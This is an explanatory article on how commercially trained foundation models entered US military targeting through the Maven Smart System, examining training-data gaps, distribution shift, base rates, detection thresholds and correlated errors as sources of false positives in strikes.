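# Commercially trained foundation models in military targeting: false positives and the gap with human judgment

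## What foundation models are and where they enter military targeting

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks. The best-known ones are the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which take in images as well as text. Their makers built them mainly for civilian work such as drafting text, writing software and answering questions. Since late 2024 the US military has run such models inside the software it uses to find, describe and rank possible targets. It relied heavily on that software in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Much of the concern about this use is about false positives, which are people or objects that a person or program wrongly marks as lawful military targets.

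Armed forces call the work of finding and watching possible targets ISTAR, short for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Most of the AI used in this work is part of decision-support systems, which gather information and propose options while a person formally makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack a target on its own.

### Training and commercial data

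A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually followed, its error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. For images, developers typically convert each picture into a series of numerical codes that the model can process alongside text, and train on pictures that come with captions or other text. Nobody has to label the buildings in those pictures as schools or barracks, and the model learns such distinctions only to the extent that they help it predict the text.

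Fine-tuning then trains the existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. A military could use it to adapt a model to its own reports and imagery.

The data for the first stage are overwhelmingly commercial, meaning web text and images, licensed material, and customer or broker data that companies gathered for civilian products, rather than data that a military collected and labelled itself. The Pentagon also buys satellite pictures from private firms, but these count as military data once military contractors have marked the launchers and ships in them to train a targeting tool.

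Little is public about how far the military versions of these models differ from the commercial ones. The Claude model used by the US military was derived from the publicly available version, according to *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*, a Punto Informatico article that relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described Grok similarly in a sworn statement of June 2026, writing that the military relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products (quoted in Common Dreams, *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used to Help Fire*). The Pentagon has wanted companies to also train models on classified surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, but computing power is a constraint. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that a senior research official complained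 that the department cannot do such training in commercial data centres and needs more secure ones. Any classified training up to that point was therefore probably small compared with the models' commercial training.

### The Maven Smart System

The main US platform for this work is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It contains two kinds of AI, which press reports often treat as one.

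The older kind is the detector, a model that marks particular kinds of object in images or video. To train one, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of pictures and give each box a class, such as "vehicle". The model is trained to reproduce these boxes and classes, and on a new picture it returns a box, a class and a confidence score. It can find only the classes it was trained on. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Staff had labelled 150,000 images by the end of that year, and the collection later grew to at least 4 million images of military objects. In November 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military, signed a seven-year contract for more labelling, worth up to $708 million.

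Civilian technology firms made these detectors too. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, described the firms' work. Google took part at first and left after a staff revolt. Clarifai, a New York start-up, had earlier trained its software to recognise wedding cakes. Microsoft at one stage found the finer categories too hard and cut the list to two, people and vehicles, so the output could not distinguish a man from a child. Manson stressed that this was an early case and that the algorithms have since improved. The detectors differ from foundation models in that people chose and labelled their training data for the military task.

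Palantir contributed the platform around the detectors, which merges many sources onto one map. Manson describes white dots on the map, each giving a spot's coordinates and elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly. According to Harper's article, the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In the same article, Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

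General-purpose language models came to military targeting later than computer vision. Palantir and Anthropic became partners in 2024, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) dates Claude's merger with Maven to the end of that year. A language model has no fixed list of classes. A user can give it intercepts, a satellite picture and a question in plain English, and it will answer in prose. Claude could also have carried out long tasks by itself, but the Pentagon did not use it that way, according to Scientific American. By one published estimate, computer vision raised the number of targets Maven could process from under 100 a day to about 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. These figures include all targets processed, whether or not they were correct.

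Many uses of language models inside Maven are unrelated to targeting. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built tools there that summarise diplomatic cables and the previous day's flights (The Vanguard USA, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, 2026). The 100,000 users therefore include people who do not work on strikes.

### From sensor to strike

Targeting begins with collecting data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications. Palantir's software puts the data into a common format. In 2024 the Maven installation at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data feeds. This stage is mostly data engineering, and neither kind of AI has a large part in it.

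Detection models scan the imagery and draw boxes around objects that match the classes they were trained to recognize. Maven outlines possible targets in yellow and friendly forces or no-strike zones in blue. Language models may also contribute to detection. The BBC reported in October 2026 that satellite and drone imagery from Maven went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets.

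An object detected and labelled "truck" must still be identified before it becomes a target, which means working out what the truck is, whose it is and what it is doing there. Much of the evidence for this is text. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the language model's contribution to Maven as scanning and summarising relevant documents, which fits this step best.

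The next step is the target database, the official record of places that planners may propose for attack and their assessed functions. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains it. Each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping it current, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Intelligence officers should verify old entries against fresh imagery, according to The New York Times (2026). Albergotti's sources say that people also review fixed targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers can ask for computer vision to compare older and newer satellite pictures, but only if they notice an anomaly first. These sources mention no role for a language model in the check. Investigators' preliminary findings trace the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated data at this step.

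The next steps are ranking the targets and matching them to weapons. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare describes a combined Maven and Claude system that builds target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by strategic importance. Stanley told a Palantir conference that Maven picks the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes munitions and an attack route. He did not attribute this to the language model, and part of it looks like conventional planning software.

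People approve targets. Officers nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander signs off, usually at three-star level, a former senior defence official told the Post. A 2012 Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, points out that the policy leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. A language model can still affect approval indirectly. Officials often used the technology when compiling the one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, according to a BBC source who had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven. A commander who works from such a brief sees evidence that software has helped to select.

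Once a strike is approved, Maven can send the order directly to a weapon system. The next step is to assess what the strike hit and whether to strike again. The Post reported that AI tools evaluate strikes, and Klare adds that the combined system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. An error in an assessment can carry over into the next list.

### Conflicting accounts of Claude's role

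Reports on the Iran campaign agree that the military used Claude. They differ on how close it came to choosing targets.

| Account (2026) | What it attributes to Claude | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 11 March | Helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers; does not directly create targets | The paper's own statement, without a named source |
| The Washington Post, 11 March | Speeds up the campaign in combination with Maven; the suggesting and ranking is Maven's | Two people familiar with its use, for the effect on speed |
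| Albergotti, 18 March | Scans and summarises documents | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, for the article as a whole |
| Lyngaas, 7 May | Sifts data to flag potential targets for commanders | Multiple sources familiar with US operations |
| Klare, May | Lists and ranks targets, as part of the combined system | None given for this passage |
| BBC, 5 October | Identifies potential targets from imagery, among other tasks | People familiar with how the military uses the technology |

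Part of the disagreement is about words. Manson recounts that the United States already used "point of interest" for the locations of Russian equipment it passed to Ukraine, and that the term covered everything short of a target, because it did not want to count as a direct participant in the war. In the formal American process, a place becomes a target when officers nominate and vet it, so a model could flag a hundred places to an analyst and still not "directly create" a target. The New York Times and Lyngaas may therefore be describing the same activity.

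It is less clear whether Claude ranked targets. Commentators have cited the Post's article as evidence that it did, but the article attributes the ranking to Maven, which also contains detectors and ordinary software. Klare's wording is ambiguous in the same way. Nearly all the sources are anonymous, and they spoke over seven months, during which the military's practice may have changed. The evidence supports the view that Claude sorted and condensed intelligence and that its output helped bring particular places to officers' attention, but it does not prove that Claude also ranked those places by priority.

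None of these six accounts supports the further claim that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask about AI's role in "making legal determinations" during the campaign, but their letter is not evidence that Claude drafted such justifications.

### Current suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic has since dropped out after a dispute over the limits it wanted on military use. It is unclear when Claude left Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said in September 2026 that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said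 the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran at the end of September or the start of October. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

As of December 2026, the models with the clearest public record of use in Maven are OpenAI's and xAI's. Michael told reporters that Maven users had newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Palantir's chief technology officer has also named Nemotron, an Nvidia model whose weights anyone can download. More companies have access to classified networks. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* also lists Amazon, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February. Such an agreement does not show that a company's model is used in targeting, and neither does the model's availability on GenAI.mil, a separate portal where staff can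 use Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for unclassified work.

Grok's part in the strikes is even less clear than Claude's. In his sworn statement, quoted in *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026), Stanley credited Maven's "frontier workflows" with enabling over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Several headlines credited Grok instead. Stanley wrote the statement to defend an xAI data centre's power supply in an environmental lawsuit, which gave him a reason to stress the model's importance. IBTimes UK's *US Reportedly Dropped '2,000 Munitions at 2,000 Distinct Targets' in Iran* notes that the filing does not describe precisely what the chatbot did.

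Much less is public about other countries. In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of Maven, which includes language models. The Post's sources said Israel also used Maven against Iran, though it was unclear which version. Israel's better-known Gospel and Lavender systems, which proposed buildings and people for attack in Gaza, are purpose-built, so they are not evidence about foundation models. Ukraine is working with Palantir to build AI on its own combat data, which is nearly the opposite of using a commercially trained model. China spends heavily on military AI, but there is little reliable public information about which models, if any, its targeting staff use.

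## What commercial training data contain and what they leave out

Commercial training data largely determine what the language models in Maven can recognise. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has enforced a rule requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The military versions may differ, but these summaries are the clearest official account of what the companies collect.

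OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the top bands on the EU's form, so the real amounts could be far larger. The text includes Common Crawl, a public web archive, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected from research repositories, government sites and document-sharing services. The company also used unpublished data from partners, conversations with ChatGPT users (subject to opt-outs), work samples that it paid professionals to write, and output from its earlier models. OpenAI describes the images as showing natural scenes, objects, people and diagrams.

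Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, months after the Iran campaign began. The amounts of text and images fall in the same bands, and the sources are similar, with printed books added, but the summary lists no video. A model with that training would probably have to treat drone footage as a series of still images.

### What is scarce or absent

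Neither company mentions infrared or radar images. There may be some among the billions of ordinary pictures, but few are publicly available. *Thermo-VL* (2026) describes the existing sets of questions and answers about paired colour and thermal pictures as small and mostly meant for testing. *T-CLIP* (2026) reports that one thermal dataset gives every picture the same caption, "An infrared thermal image". A model cannot learn from that caption which of two engines is warm. *Thermo-VL* partly fills the gap by converting colour photographs into artificial thermal ones, but a colour photograph does not record heat, so the heat shown in the artificial images is a guess.

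Public collections that pair radar images with text are also small. The largest listed in *XLSAR-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has about 366,000 images, less than 0.04% of a billion.

Little of the enormous quantity of combat drone video is likely to reach a chatbot's training data, because armed forces control most of it. Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs platform holds pictures from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays The New York Times, says the archive includes labelled thermal footage and trucks filmed in the dark. Up to 12 British firms will be able to train models on it, but Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that the data will stay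 inside Ukraine's protected system. In June, Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reported that a military dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users had added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage.

Even Ukraine's labels record only what an object is, such as a tank or an artillery piece, and not whether anyone could lawfully attack it. For a pickup truck, that depends on who is using it, for what, and when, so a useful label would have to include a dated legal finding and the evidence for it. Military lawyers make such findings when they review strikes, but their files are generally classified, as are most intelligence reports. Apart from leaks, neither is on the web for crawlers to collect.

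Feedback is scarce for a different reason. A military often does not find out that it was wrong, whereas an email company quickly learns of its spam filter's mistakes because users retrieve messages from the junk folder. *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023), a commentary by three RAND researchers, cites an earlier RAND report that attributed the Pentagon's failures to protect civilians partly to a lack of the data and technology needed to detect risks to civilians and verify reports of harm. The record is also lopsided. A strike may lead to an investigation, but if officers decide to leave a truck alone, usually nobody checks whether it was military.

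The last gap is ordinary life in war zones. RAND researchers warned that elderly, poor and rural people are less active online and may therefore be underrepresented in the data. War probably makes this worse, because much of what outsiders publish about a place at war concerns the fighting. A model may have been trained on many photographs of Yemeni pickups carrying gunmen and very few of pickups carrying goats. Nobody has published a count, so this is a plausible guess.

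### Why the training cut-off matters

A model has no information about events after its training data end unless someone supplies it. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran to May 2026, and some other data run to 6 August. Anthropic gives July 2026 as the latest date for "some data". The Dublin research group AIAL, which grades developers' public summaries of their training data, criticised that wording in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The date of the newest document does not show how much of the collection is recent. People also keep writing about an event for years, so training data usually contain little about the months just before the cut-off.

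Companies can fill particular gaps in a model's training data through its standing instructions. Anthropic used the instructions for Claude Opus 5 to describe an export-control dispute that happened after the training data end, so that the model would not give wrong answers about it. The programmer Simon Willison published the part of the instructions that contains this description.

An intelligence analyst can do the same by giving the model fresh imagery and reports. The danger arises when the analyst supplies nothing recent and the model fills the gap from its training. Suppose that most web pages about a walled compound describe it as a militia base, but an aid agency took it over last spring. The model could still describe a militia base, with no sign that the description is out of date. Outdated records can cause the same error without a language model, as they appear to have done in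 the Minab school strike.

### Distribution shift

The general name for a mismatch between training and use is distribution shift. Let x be what a model receives, such as a picture, and y the correct answer, such as "military vehicle" or "civilian vehicle". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of picture and answer. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between training and use:

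P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

The joint distribution can be written as P(x) · P(y | x) or as P(y) · P(x | y), where the bar means "given". Any of these factors can change, and it matters which one does. For example, a model whose training pictures of pickup trucks were mostly colour photographs from advertisements and war reporting might be used in three settings.

At night, a drone's thermal camera shows a pickup as a grey shape with a bright bonnet, but the truck is as civilian or as military as it would be by day. P(x) has changed while P(y | x) has stayed the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. In *ThermEval*, Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of change affects models trained mostly on visible light. They tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions about thermal pictures. Most could tell a thermal picture from a colour one. When asked which of two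 people had the warmer forehead, nose or chest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right 74% of the time, compared with 84% for people and 50% for guessing. When asked for a temperature, some smaller models seemed to ignore the picture and answered 37°C, normal body temperature.

More training on relevant images closes part of this gap. After the researchers fine-tuned a small model, its average error in counting people in thermal street scenes fell from 3.55 to 1.85, close to the human figure of 1.73. Its score on the comparison between two people rose only from 44% to 58%.

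In a farming town far from the front, pickups may look just like those in the training photographs, but almost none are military. The share of military pickups, P(y), has changed, while the appearance of each kind, P(x | y), has stayed the same. This is called label shift. If half the pickups in the training data were military, and a load under canvas was four times as common on military trucks as on civilian ones, a canvas-covered truck in those data had an 80% chance of being military. If only one pickup in a hundred in the town is military, the odds become 4 × 1/99, and the chance falls to about 4%. Someone who knows the true share of military pickups in the town can make this correction, but in a war that share is often a guess, and a language model that answers in prose may not give a probability to correct.

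In the last setting, a district where farmers keep rifles and take them to weddings, the picture shows a pickup with armed men in the back. In war photography such a picture nearly always shows fighters, but here it often shows wedding guests. P(y | x) itself has changed, which is called concept shift. A sharper camera would not help, because the picture would still not show who the men are, where they set out from, or what people in the district normally do. If x included those facts, the link between x and y might stay the same from one district to the next. Finding and using such facts takes contextual reasoning, which means judging what a person or object is from surroundings, history and purpose, and noticing when information is missing or old. This reasoning also suffers the most when training data contain little about ordinary life.

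Real cases can combine all three. A drone flying over that district at night would capture images unlike those in the training data, showing a mostly civilian population whose habits resemble those of fighters.

### The argument of Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argued that militaries may need to keep their AI systems separate from commercial foundation models. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and Meredith Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Much of their paper concerns what adversaries could do with these models. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, which draws on interviews with them, comes closer to the problem of false positives. Wrongly putting someone on a marketing list does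 little harm, but wrongly putting them on a list of potential targets could get an innocent person killed.

Their case rests on four premises: neural networks fail outside their training distribution, open-source intelligence is contaminated, personal data in commercial models become targeting data, and nobody can trace what went into a model.

#### Failure outside the training distribution

Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". Taken literally, this claim is contradicted by results from 2026. Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP in November. This problem in theoretical computer science had been open since the late 1970s, so the models had no existing proof to copy. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude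 Opus 5 also leads ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar interactive environments. The claim could be defended by counting a new proof as inside the distribution because it recombines known methods, but then "outside the distribution" might mean no more than "whatever models get wrong", and the claim would predict nothing.

These successes came in areas where a model's answers can be checked in ways that target identifications cannot. A program called Lean can check each step of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, and an interactive environment responds to what the model does. Such checks let developers reward confirmed answers many thousands of times during training, and they let users throw wrong answers away afterwards. OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and posted solutions or progress on 372 of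 them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is a remarkable result in mathematics, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The problems were much harder than recognising a truck, so the success rate does not carry over to targeting. But nobody can sort correct identifications from wrong ones afterwards in the same way, least of all before the strike.

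It is unclear whether the underlying skill carries over to tasks where answers can't be checked. *ThermEval* gives some reason to think that general progress helps with unfamiliar material. On its comparison between two people, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57% and its successor 74%, though the testers had not fine-tuned either model on thermal images. But those questions had known answers to score against. There is often no reliable record of whether the men in a pickup are fighters, so a model could get better or worse at judging this without anyone noticing.

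There is good support for a weaker version of the premise, which is that models tend to be less accurate on data unlike their training data, by an amount that is hard to predict. Fine-tuning also improves some abilities more than others. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, it raised a small model's score on questions about radar scenes from 34% to 75% but did not improve its ability to locate objects.

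#### Contaminated open sources

Open-source intelligence is information that anyone can obtain, such as news, social media posts and public videos. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Primer Technologies, a defence contractor that advertised software to write targeting reports automatically from open-source intelligence. They object that misinformation campaigns and military deception make such material much less useful to units in the field.

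False posts do contaminate commercial training data, and RAND researchers, who are far more hopeful about these models, also warn that models could amplify false narratives. This is a good reason to corroborate sources but a weak reason to separate military models from commercial ones. A false post can do harm in two ways. It can enter the training data, where it is one document among billions and will rarely determine what a model writes about a particular house, unless almost nothing else about the place is online. Or an analyst can give the post to the model as current evidence, which is how Primer's software was meant to be used. In that case the training data don't matter, because a model trained only on military data could repeat the same false post, and so could a tired analyst.

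#### Personal data as targeting data

Companies collect personal data to sell advertisements and rank search results. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that once such data are in a commercial model, the model links them to target lists. This would require the model to retain facts about particular people and a user to extract them. OpenAI says it filters its data to reduce personal information. Khlaaf and colleagues respond that no known method reliably prevents a model from revealing such information.

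A shorter route is to buy the data and have a model analyse them. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* says that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. It also cites studies in which language models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some interviewees in a published collection, even though the publishers had removed identifying details. The article is about surveillance of Americans and does not connect this to a strike, but Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and CIA, once said that "we kill people based on metadata". He was apparently referring to drone strikes under President Obama, well before today's language models.

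The paper's examples of actual targeting are Israel's Lavender and related systems, which drew on personal data about people in Gaza. Defense One's article wrongly calls these purpose-built systems foundation models, a mistake the paper avoids. In the same article, Khlaaf gives the example of such a system wrongly treating people as suspect because they share a WhatsApp group with a Hamas member. This is another case of concept shift, since being in the group means one thing for a recruit and another for a cousin or a plumber. A language model could draw the same bad inference from the same chat records, but no publicly documented strike began that way.

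Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine cannot build something like Lavender because it has no detailed surveillance data on Russia's whole population. A military's ability to target individuals depends first on the data it holds about them. The paper recommends removing personal data from commercial training sets, but militaries would still have the data they buy or intercept.

#### Tracing what went in

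Safety-critical engineering normally requires traceability, which means documenting every component and where it came from. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models cannot meet this standard because their makers rely on unknown web sources and on many workers who label data and rate answers.

Public evidence suggests that developers disclose little about their training data. In August 2026, AIAL had found 39 of the EU training-data summaries and believed that 20 more were missing. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and most cited Common Crawl without giving the version, which would have shown which pages were included. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* later listed 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data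 among the most opaque areas. Part of the fall may be due to changes in some of the criteria and the addition of new companies that year.

The training data of some models can be traced, at least in part. AIAL gives an A for transparency to Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative. Among the model families publicly linked to Maven, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 gets a B, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and Grok 4.5 a C. These grades measure what outsiders can learn from a summary, and a developer's own records, or what the Pentagon sees under contract, may be more informative. After a mistaken identification, the important question is whether a particular sentence in the model's answer came from a report the analyst supplied, an old web page or a plausible guess, and even a full inventory of the training data would not answer it.

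The paper also argues that commercial models give adversaries new ways to tamper with military systems or extract information from them.

### The case for broad training

RAND researchers argued nearly the opposite in October 2023, about a year before Claude entered Maven: that foundation models could reduce civilian harm because of their broad training. Evidence about danger to civilians is spread over intelligence assessments, aid agencies' reports, journalism and social media, often in local dialects, and it arrives faster than people can read it. A model could combine this evidence. It could also compare a planned strike with past ones and flag anomalies, or use satellite images to identify places where civilians were likely to gather.

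They were comparing the models with people who had made serious mistakes. Their examples were the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the civilian deaths in the battle of Raqqa and a strike on a wedding procession in Yemen. A US Central Command spokesman had blamed erroneous strikes on misinterpretation, confirmation bias and incomplete information, all of which can occur without a computer.

The wedding case shows what broad training might add. A detector with only the classes "person" and "vehicle" would mark the people and vehicles in the same way whether or not the cars had garlands. A foundation model has probably been trained on pictures and descriptions of weddings from many countries, so it could identify a line of pickups as a possible wedding convoy even if nobody had labelled wedding convoys for that purpose. This is an advantage in unusual scenes, and Khlaaf and colleagues give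 it little attention.

The commentary was a proposal, however, and reported no test of whether a model would have caught any of the errors it listed. It also said that foundation models lack human contextual reasoning and should supplement analysts rather than replace them. The hope that a model could catch such errors is most convincing when the model looks for signs of civilians in a strike that people have already proposed. A false alarm then causes a delay and a second look, whereas a false alarm from a model that proposes targets can put a wedding on the target list. In both uses, the model needs some information about what weddings look like in that district, and RAND's researchers expected the data to miss rural and poor communities.

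## How false positives arise: thresholds, rare targets and poor conditions

Suppose a model examines vehicles and marks the ones it classes as missile launchers. A marked launcher is a true positive, and a marked milk lorry is a false positive. A launcher that the model leaves unmarked is a false negative, and an unmarked lorry is a true negative. Engineers turn counts of these outcomes into rates:

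- Sensitivity (s) is the share of real targets that the model marks.
- The false-positive rate (f) is the share of non-targets that it marks.
- Precision is the share of marked items that really are targets.

A false-positive rate of 2% means that the model marks 2% of the harmless vehicles as targets. If harmless vehicles far outnumber real targets, most of the alarms can be false even at that rate. People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct.

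The rates also depend on what counts as a target. Tests of detectors usually measure only whether the label fits the object, so a detector could have perfect precision for trucks even if most of the trucks it marked belonged to farmers.

### Moving the threshold

A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the lowest score at which a box appears on the screen. In the following invented example, the same detector runs at different thresholds over an area containing 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers.

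| Threshold | s | f | Launchers marked | Other vehicles marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.98 | 0.10 | 49 | 995 | 5% |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| High | 0.60 | 0.002 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 15 correctly marked launchers and about 179 harmless vehicles, so only about 8% of the added marks are right. Lowering it again, from middle to low, adds 4 more launchers and 796 more false alarms. The lowest-scoring entries on a list are therefore much less reliable than the list's overall precision suggests.

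The best threshold depends on the harm each error does. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, M the harm of missing a launcher and W the harm of wrongly marking something else. The expected harm of marking the vehicle is (1 − p)W, and the expected harm of leaving it unmarked is pM, so marking it is better when

p > W / (W + M)

A low threshold suits a search tool whose marks only prompt an analyst to take another look, because W is then a few wasted minutes. The same threshold can be far too low for a list of things to attack, where a mark can lead quickly to a strike and W may be somebody's life.

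Project Maven's first users had the problems of a low threshold. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the detectors first sent to Somalia were "picking up everything". The detectors also assessed each video frame separately, so their marks flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. The project then sent someone who understood drone footage to work alongside the analysts and adjust how they used it. Eventually the software marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. A stricter threshold would have removed many useless marks, but it might also have removed the mark on that person.

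The team also had to choose between drawing a box around an object and covering it with a blob. A blob could hide whether a man had a weapon on his shoulder, which an analyst would need to see to reject a false alarm.

A language model that answers in prose often has no visible threshold, but the wording of the request has a similar effect. "List every vehicle that could be a launcher" will usually produce a longer list than "list only the launchers you are sure of". An officer who rephrases the question therefore changes the balance of errors, and can't know by how much unless someone has measured s and f for both wordings.

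### Rare targets

The base rate, b, is the share of real targets among everything examined. Marked targets make up bs of the total, and marked non-targets make up (1 − b)f, so

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

In the invented example, b is 50 in 10,000, or 0.005. At the middle threshold, the formula gives 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.0199), or about 18%. This detector finds 90% of the launchers and correctly ignores 98% of the other vehicles, but more than four in five of its marks are wrong.

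The same detector would be far more precise where hostile targets are common. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson relays an argument people have made to her that errors would matter less in a possible Pacific war than in a city, because nearly everything left in a declared zone would be hostile if commercial ships had had time to leave. If half the vessels in the zone were hostile, a detector with s = 0.9 and f = 0.02 would have a precision of about 98%, compared with about 2% in a city with one launcher among every 2,000 vehicles. The argument depends on civilians having left. A fishing crew that missed the warning would be in great danger, because officers would have good statistical reasons to believe the detector if it marked the boat as hostile.

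A fair objection to examples like the one with 10,000 vehicles is that armed forces rarely search at random. If an intercepted call places a launcher in a certain valley, analysts will look there, and the base rate will be higher than in the country as a whole, provided the tip is accurate. After a bad tip, they will be searching a valley full of farm vehicles while believing that the base rate is high.

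Base rates also change during a campaign. If strikes destroy 40 of the 50 launchers and the detector works as well as before, it will mark 9 of the 10 remaining launchers and the same 199 other vehicles, so precision will fall from 18% to about 4%. Officers who learned to trust the detector in the first week would then have much less reason to trust it.

Even when precision stays the same, more marks mean more false ones. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) also reports that Maven's processing capacity rose from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. If a hypothetical 5% of those were wrong, the number of errors someone would have to catch would rise from 50 a day to 250.

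### Second checks and shared errors

The usual remedy for low precision is another check. If that check passes 90% of the real launchers and 10% of the vehicles mistaken for launchers, about 40 of the 45 launchers and 20 of the 199 other vehicles remain, and precision rises from 18% to about 67%. The check also rejects four or five launchers that the detector had found.

Now suppose the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the detector, and passes 90% of the false alarms as well. About 40 launchers and 179 other vehicles get through, and precision is still 18%. Every vehicle on the list has two confirmations, but the second gives officers no more reason to believe that the vehicle is a launcher. If the check passed half the false alarms, precision would be about 29%.

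The value of the second check therefore depends on how it performs on the vehicles that the detector wrongly flagged. An ordinary test may not measure this, because these vehicles are a small and unusual group. A model could correctly dismiss 98% of all harmless vehicles and still accept most of the 199 false alarms.

Two models trained on similar data may well accept the same false alarms. For example, a grain trailer's raised conveyor could look like a launch tube. If the web has thousands of captioned photographs of launchers and hardly any of such trailers, two companies that independently train on the web will have the same gap. Their models can also learn the same errors from wrong captions, or one can learn them from the other's output. Poor images may also cause false alarms, because any model, like any person, has to guess when a vehicle covers only a few blurred pixels.

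The best measurements of shared errors come from text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore not be better at catching one another's mistakes.

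The same researchers also used one model's answers to grade another's, which is close to a second check. The grading model accepted wrong answers when it had made the same mistake itself, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

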